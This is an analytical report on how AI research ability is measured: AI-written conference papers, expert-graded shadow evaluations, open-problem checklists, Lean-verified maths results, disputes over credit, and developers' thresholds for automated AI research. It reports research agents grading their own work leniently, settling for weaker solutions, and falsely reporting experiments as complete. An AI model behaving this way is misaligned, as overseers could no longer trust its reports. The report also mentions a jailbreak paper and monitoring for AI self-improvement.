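Every TasteVal task comes with a scoring rule, but someone who writes a research paper has to decide what would count as an answer. To test this broader skill, some developers have had AI agents write whole papers and submitted them to scientific conferences. Acceptance is an appealing criterion because reviewers outside the test make the decision and apply the standard they use for papers written by people. The strength of this evidence depends on how consistently reviewers decide and on what the developer did before and after submitting.

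### Two early acceptances

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. In 2025 the team sent three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that a paper on a failed attempt to make neural networks generalise better received an average score of 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance. The reviewers rejected the other two, which were about mislabelled training data and pest detection.

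The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never made a final decision. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers said they would very probably have accepted the one successful paper. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, and about two would be accepted on average. One success in three is therefore roughly what a slightly below-average set of workshop papers would achieve. The team's researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

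The system wrote every word, but people chose the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues say that they selected papers for relevance to the workshop, working code and correct formatting. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) says that the team submitted the three papers it thought were best. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is a good answer to doubts about whether the system wrote the papers, but the filtering still makes its success rate look higher than it was.

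Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test in 2025, when ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted one of its papers for the main proceedings. The paper describes a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. ACL (2025) reports accepting 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main conference, or about 20%. The website CSPaper reports that Zochi's paper ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions.

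Intology claims, in an announcement reposted as *zochi publishes a paper*, that Zochi passed peer review "independently". But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the rebuttal. A good rebuttal, the written reply to the reviewers, can persuade them to raise their scores, so the acceptance reflects the skill of Intology's staff as well as Zochi's.

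Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Nature published research describing The AI Scientist. The researchers wrote this account of their system, so its publication is not another success for a paper written by the system.

### How often reviewers disagree

In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to a summary of both experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

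The two figures are consistent. Suppose two committees each accept 250 of the same 1,000 papers and disagree on 250. Each must have accepted 125 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its choices. They agreed on the other 125, twice the roughly 63 expected if they had picked papers at random. The correlation between the two sets of decisions is about 0.33, which measures their reliability. The formula for attenuation then implies that even a perfect measure of whatever the committees are jointly judging would correlate only about √0.33, or 0.58, with one committee's decisions.

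In the same example, each committee accepts one in six of the papers that the other rejects (125 of 750). A developer could therefore get some rejected papers accepted just by resubmitting them.

Reviewers also leave much unchecked. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that cited at least one work that does not exist. A false reference does not make a paper's results wrong. But inaccurate citations are common in The AI Scientist's papers, so peer review may be weak at catching the mistakes AI systems tend to make.

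Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer and used it to compare papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different language models. Papers from newer models scored higher, and those from the most recent came close to workshop standard on average. On human papers from 2025, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected, was 66%. They calculate the same figure for a NeurIPS committee when its decisions are compared with a second committee's decisions on the same papers. But the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human committee accepted 17% of those that the second committee had rejected. The upward trend may be real, but the claim that the newest papers come close to workshop standard depends on a lenient automated reviewer.

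### Attempts that nobody reports

An agent can write a paper cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A much better system, with a 50% chance of acceptance per paper, would have only a 75% chance of at least one acceptance if its developer submitted two. An accepted paper is therefore weak evidence of a system's ability unless the developer also reports how many papers the system wrote, how people chose among them and how many they submitted. Yamada and colleagues report that they submitted three papers to one workshop and nowhere else.

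Outsiders often lack the records to check a paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, mostly for computational research. The developers of 83% of the systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% described any method for checking that a result was new, though this figure is less certain because a second person who classified the systems agreed with the first less often on this point.

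### Grading by the authors of an unpublished paper

Kirgis and colleagues replaced anonymous reviewers with researchers who had already spent months on the problem. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The paper's authors then grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The research question in the first was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality as a position in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The question in the second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits,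 rented GPUs and web access. The team intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline and ask for more readable drafts.

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the detector paper 1, a strong rejection. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem themselves. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

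Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. After a few detection signals failed, one agent concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and made narrower claims instead of designing better experiments.
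- They did not backtrack. The detector agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent.
- They drifted from their instructions. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

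The team then repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, to check whether OpenClaw, the software that ran the first agents, had caused the failures. The new agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had mostly used artificial changes to data, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. This makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but the team judged the result from its own reading of the paper and logs, without a score from the original authors.

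The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also co-authored the study, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, remarked in an aside that it "basically misses the point of our paper". He said he would leave this out of a real review, but he might have reacted the same way to a good paper that took a different approach.

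Most of the objections, however, do not depend on the graders' approach. For example, the personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which is nearly circular. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper raised a similar objection, and it never recommended accepting any draft. Its reviews only weakly support the human verdicts, because nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good paper.

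A fairer design would give human researchers the same question and six days, and have the original authors grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. It would also show how much a person could achieve in that time. The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing power.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, because an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of cases. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are more informative than two near misses would be, but a single author drafted each review, so the reliability of the grades is unknown. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation.

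### Open problems without a reference answer

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer, stronger models on 15 open problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, so in place of reference answers they set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned the conditions into detailed checklists, which the scientists corrected.

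Graders set the standard before seeing any attempts, which makes it harder for them to favour their own solution. One part of each checklist covered integrity, for example whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs. The other part covered the research, including the files each agent had to submit and the scientific goals it had to reach. The agents knew all the conditions and had no time limit.

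Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Research items passed | Papers that passed every integrity item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |

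Requiring a paper to pass every item is very strict. An agent with an independent 84% chance of passing each item would pass all 20 items on a checklist only about 3% of the time. Many failures concerned documentation, with 128 submissions lacking adequate files or records, such as a dated plan. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets. When Lee and colleagues required papers to pass only 90% of the items in the scientists' success conditions, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met the standard.

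Nobody has shown that a person could satisfy all the conditions either. Good human work can fail an expert's check. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected some human-written code that had already been merged. Without a human baseline like METR's, it is hard to know how far an agent that scores zero falls below a competent scientist.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to misrepresent its results, but none of the same model's 15 papers passed every integrity item in Lee and colleagues' test. The difference probably comes from what each team counted. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or distorted evidence, whereas Lee and colleagues failed any paper with even one mismatch between the paper and its code. Carelessness can produce such mismatches. For example, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that its experiments had run, but based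 it on an incomplete list. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four others in the original plan had never started.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 attempts. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. This closely resembles the failure to backtrack in the shadow evaluations and occurred across many more problems and models.

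GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the highest-scoring agent. Any bias towards its own work cannot explain why every paper failed, but it could have widened its lead over the other agents. To check the grader, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess three anonymous AI papers on their own problems. Where the checklists covered a scientist's point, the grader agreed with all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met its goal, 80% of the criticisms a reviewer might make, and 69% of the points about scientific quality and impact. Because no paper passed, even the perfect agreement on goals doesn't show whether the grader would recognise a complete success.

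In both studies, scientists chose the questions, so neither tested whether an agent can find a problem worth studying.

### The case for small, open-world evaluations

Shadow evaluations are an example of what Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call open-world evaluations (*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*). In these evaluations, researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and judge its attempts mainly by studying the logs. People may help the agent past obstacles that have little to do with the skill being tested.

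Benchmark tasks must be precise enough to score automatically, which also makes it easy for developers to inflate scores through training. Scores can also be too low, for example if a website's CAPTCHA blocks an agent. Long tasks are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, but one well-documented attempt may be enough if the aim is to find out what agents can do at their best, before the ability becomes cheap and common.

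In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to publish an app in Apple's App Store. The agent built a simple app for breathing exercises, which Apple approved after ten days. Someone had to help the agent find its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Apple's approval is an outcome outside the test, like a conference acceptance, and it has a similar weakness, since Apple let through a phone number that the agent had made up and a sound switch that did not work.

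Kapoor and colleagues accept several objections to such trials. Nobody can repeat a trial exactly, because the web changes. Results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two agents, so these trials are unsuitable for ranking models. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for people to read in full. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone. One agent's attempt at one task is also not enough to calculate a correlation with a benchmark.

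People can also disagree about what a trial measured. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It could compile Linux, the operating system, but users complained that it failed on the simplest test program when they first installed it. The project was impressive as a test of sustained work but less so as a test of producing usable software. Researchers on the shadow evaluations also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgment or became fixed on their first idea.

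These objections matter less when an agent succeeds. One published app proves that an agent can publish one, as long as the researchers record all the help it received. Two rejected papers leave open whether agents can do open-ended research, because a newer model or better software might succeed on the same questions.

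## Test problems and new discoveries in mathematics and biology

Conference reviewers and app stores can approve work without checking all of it, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Evaluators can therefore test an AI system on problems that nobody has solved and compare the result with its score on problems that have known answers. In results reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on research-level test problems but solved only 2 of 68 open problems (3%).

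### Known answers and open problems

Both sets belong to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's programme for testing AI on advanced mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of the programme's benchmark, which consists of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for it. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number, and a program compares it with the model's answer, so the model does not have to prove anything.

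Like the coding benchmarks, Tier 4 contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems in January 2026, one of them in the program that graded the answers. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%.

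OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. There is little sign that this access raised its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those OpenAI had not seen, a difference that was not statistically significant.

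The open problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of Erdős's problems on a website, and 652 of them were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult of these for a benchmark of 68 conjectures, which he and Adamczewski describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

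Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A separate program then confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and passes Lean's check when rerun from scratch. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It can use mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet.

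GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures under these rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and his colleagues at Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with more money, and it solved three others:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
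| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of products of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees contained in networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, and the other four models failed on both. That makes a real difference in ability more likely. The totals alone, two successes against none, could easily be luck if every conjecture were equally hard, because a model with a 3% chance on each would fail on all 68 about 13% of the time.

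Neither GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 nor its 3% on Bloom's list shows how close it is to mastering research mathematics. The people who wrote Tier 4 knew the answers, so at least one person could solve each problem. Bloom's list contains only problems that everyone who tried, including other AI systems, had failed to solve. It therefore excludes the three to five Erdős problems of this standard that Bloom estimated AI had already solved. Some of the 68 problems on the list may be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

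The two tests also require different work. A Lean proof must be complete, whereas a model can reach the right number on Tier 4 by an argument with gaps in it. Writing the Lean proof can take much more work than finding the idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points. The written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore solve a conjecture but run out of money before it could prove it in Lean.

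These results can't show whether Tier 4 scores predict success on open problems. Four of the five models scored zero on the open problems, so there is almost no variation to predict. A larger budget might reveal some, but GPT-6 Astra's attempts, including the benchmark run, cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved, and 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

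AI has since become better at solving the open problems, or at least AI that the public cannot use has. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI that month. The 3% score was accurate for one model on one budget, but within two months it was a poor guide to what AI could do.

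### Correct, new and important

A proof can be correct without being new or important. Lean checks only correctness, and only for the exact statement in the file, so someone still has to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians think it means.

OpenAI's most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed in the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model constructed a blowup in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. The construction depends on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid,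 which the official problem allows.

Most mathematicians who commented accepted the result because of the Lean version, not because they had followed the 166-page paper. In September, Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he did not think any person had completely verified it.

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof differs from the proof in the original paper. One step in the original proof controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result uses a different calculation and needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker and doesn't confirm the original step.

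Bastounis and his co-authors use a school-level example to explain how this can happen. The task is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked the model to write it in Lean. The model returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Lean accepted the new proof, but that was no evidence that the original was sound.

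Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof is enough to test whether AI can settle an open problem, but testing whether it can write a mathematical paper also requires checking the paper.

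The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it has not finished its review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. A result for the version without an outside force remains unconfirmed. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a paper claiming a blowup in that case too. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

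On the same day, Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean that he said proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. The organisation that develops Lean and a group that supports its library examined the statement and the proof, and certified them the next day. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, published a few days later, says that no outsider had yet reported checking the statement, but the newspaper probably missed the certificate, which explicitly covers the statement.

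OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). People will have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs by reading them.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI models on problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors had already solved each problem but had never published the proof, so they knew that a solution existed and that no model could have memorised it. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in the first round. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

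For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Two or three referees, from a pool of thirty, reviewed each of 39 proofs without knowing its source. The referees judged novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions, as journal referees do. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 7 of the 10 problems had a passing proof from at least one system. Any single system may have passed on far fewer. Refereeing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in the same way would take about 1,400 to 2,200 reviews.

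Judging novelty also requires referees. The first solution to a problem is new in one sense, but it may only rearrange known methods. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved first were obscure and needed only small changes to standard techniques. Bloom chose problems that many people had worked on because their solutions are more likely to need new ideas, though he accepts that some may have simple answers. His first look at GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 suggests that they contain three distinct arguments rather than repeating one lucky find.

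OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is an important result built on older methods. In October the company said that a model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium problem. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. A committee of five physicists confirmed in November that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work.

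Importance is the hardest of the three to judge, partly because mathematicians want a proof to explain why something is true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, accepts that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct but says the paper "doesn't teach us much" so far. That could change when someone rewrites it. Early judgments of importance may be wrong in either direction, and some papers gain recognition only decades later.

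The result on Erdős's first problem was clearly important before anyone had absorbed the proof. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form a set of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Bloom found the argument easier to understand after he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, so a person did part of the work that makes the result useful to others.

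### Who made the discovery

A discovery is evidence of an AI system's ability only if the system made it. If people supplied the main idea, the outcome partly measures their ability, which is a form of criterion contamination.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" can mean anything from finding the system to noticing something in data that others had collected.

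To use the enzyme system as a criterion, an evaluator would need to know what the Copenhagen group had already concluded, what it told Claude, and what Claude added. Dated laboratory records and complete logs of Claude's work could settle most of this. If Claude only restated the group's findings, the discovery is not evidence that it can do biological research. If it took a step that the group had missed in four years, the evidence could be strong, even though the group deserves much of the credit. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so the claim about the enzymes needs laboratory evidence whoever made the discovery.

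The dispute over Navier–Stokes is better documented. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related equations with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, where they kept drafts. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

Buckmaster believes OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than the company admits, but he describes his evidence as circumstantial. He also says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and points out that the proofs differ.

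OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times reports that, after its own investigation, the company ruled out any influence from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex, including through training. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

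Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the agents had some help. The rumour suggested that the problem could now be solved, which is valuable information when deciding where to spend millions of dollars. After an early success with a related set of equations, OpenAI's staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other Millennium problems, gave them that solution, and passed the best ideas between groups. The result is good evidence of what the agents can prove with this kind of direction, but weaker evidence that they can decide what to work on.

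Alpöge divides the credit more clearly in his account of the Riemann proof. He says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. This is the recollection of one person, who works for the company that makes Claude, but it gives evaluators specific claims to check against the logs.

### Choosing the problems before the attempts

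Announced proofs, like accepted papers, are hard to interpret when nobody reports the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as a selection of results on long-standing problems. OpenAI said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in twenty had worked, the ten results would have taken 200 attempts and up to $400,000.

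The mathematician Terence Tao made the same objection in a lecture that year, and added that companies often do not reveal how much people guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Naming the problems in advance addresses several of these objections. Everyone knows which problems the model tried, so failures count as well as successes. Bloom also had to say which problems mattered before he knew which ones AI would solve. Afterward, people may decide that a famous problem was never very deep because it has a short solution, and a company may call an obscure problem important because its model solved it.

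The percentage solved still depends on who chooses the problems. Tsoukalas and others ran an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean, and it settled nine, or 2.5%. This is close to GPT-6 Astra's 3%, but their list included easier variants and separate parts of the same problem. Bloom's list reflects his own taste. Seven of his problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, so one insight might solve several of them.

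A fixed list also gets harder to use over time, because later models may have read the published solutions during training. Epoch AI plans to drop problems solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. That is fair to each model, but the remaining problems will be the ones that no earlier attempt had solved, so a falling score might only mean that the easier problems had been removed.

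The larger omission is the skill of choosing a question, since someone else has already chosen it. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this and cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. Their benchmark gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, although mathematicians might consider that a conclusive result about the conjecture. It also excludes questions that need a long chain of new definitions, because a conjecture must be easy to state with the concepts already in Lean's library.

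No list of open problems can test whether a model would invent a concept that nobody had asked for. In 1859, Riemann connected the distribution of primes to the zeros of what is now called the zeta function, and his hypothesis is about those zeros. An 1858 list of the best open problems about primes could have included how far the number of primes below a given value differs from the estimates, but not the Riemann hypothesis.

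## How AI developers judge that a capability threshold has been reached

AI developers have to decide how to secure a model, and whether to release it, before anyone knows what people will do with it. The largest developers have published safety frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model much more dangerous. A developer tests each new model, judges whether it has reached a threshold, and if it has, tightens security, monitoring or limits on use.

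Most capability thresholds describe effects in the world, such as faster AI research or a novice's ability to make a biological weapon. Developers test for something easier to measure, so the precautions tied to a threshold will come at the right time only if the test results predict those effects.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version as two conditions:

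- Anthropic observes or expects that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's part in the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development, by the time it crosses this threshold. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.

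Other companies set different thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest threshold for self-improvement is either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress that takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. A company that had doubled its pace of progress because of AI would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's highest one.

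### From task suites to staff surveys

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on sets of AI research tasks, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Most of this evidence was not public.

Task suites are most useful for ruling a danger out, because a model that can't repair a small training program almost certainly can't replace a research team. They stop being informative once models pass the tasks, since those models may still be unable to do the rest of the team's work. This has already happened with a benchmark that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes that public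 benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. In late 2025, METR (2025) still listed the relation between benchmark scores and real-world capabilities as something it needed to understand better.

A critic whose comments wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong noted that Anthropic's own AI research tests were also all close to saturation in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.) In a survey included in the card, the staff who used the model most reported a median gain of 2x.

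Staff reported much higher figures in later polls. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate of about 4x for their output with Claude Mythos Preview, gentic.news reports. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated their productivity at about 12x on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The polls had different respondents and methods, so the rise from 2x to 12x is not a reliable trend.

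Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one way to interpret a true fourfold productivity gain. Under this interpretation, Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if all its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

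In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, the size of the reported gain depended on how the question was worded. Respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x but a gain of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. These can differ because the extra tasks someone finishes with AI may be the least important ones. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work to 1.3x in March 2025. METR's first randomised trial, which began in February 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial involved different people and measured time rather than value, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust remembered gains.

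### From a researcher's output to the pace of research

Records of work avoid some of the problems with surveys but require more assumptions. When Thomas Kwa inferred more than a twofold uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, in a note that METR (2026) published, he started from a standard formula in economics:

uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output rose, here eight, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for less of the other work. If the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, researchers could have used at most about twice as much code, so the eightfold rise suggests that it is not.

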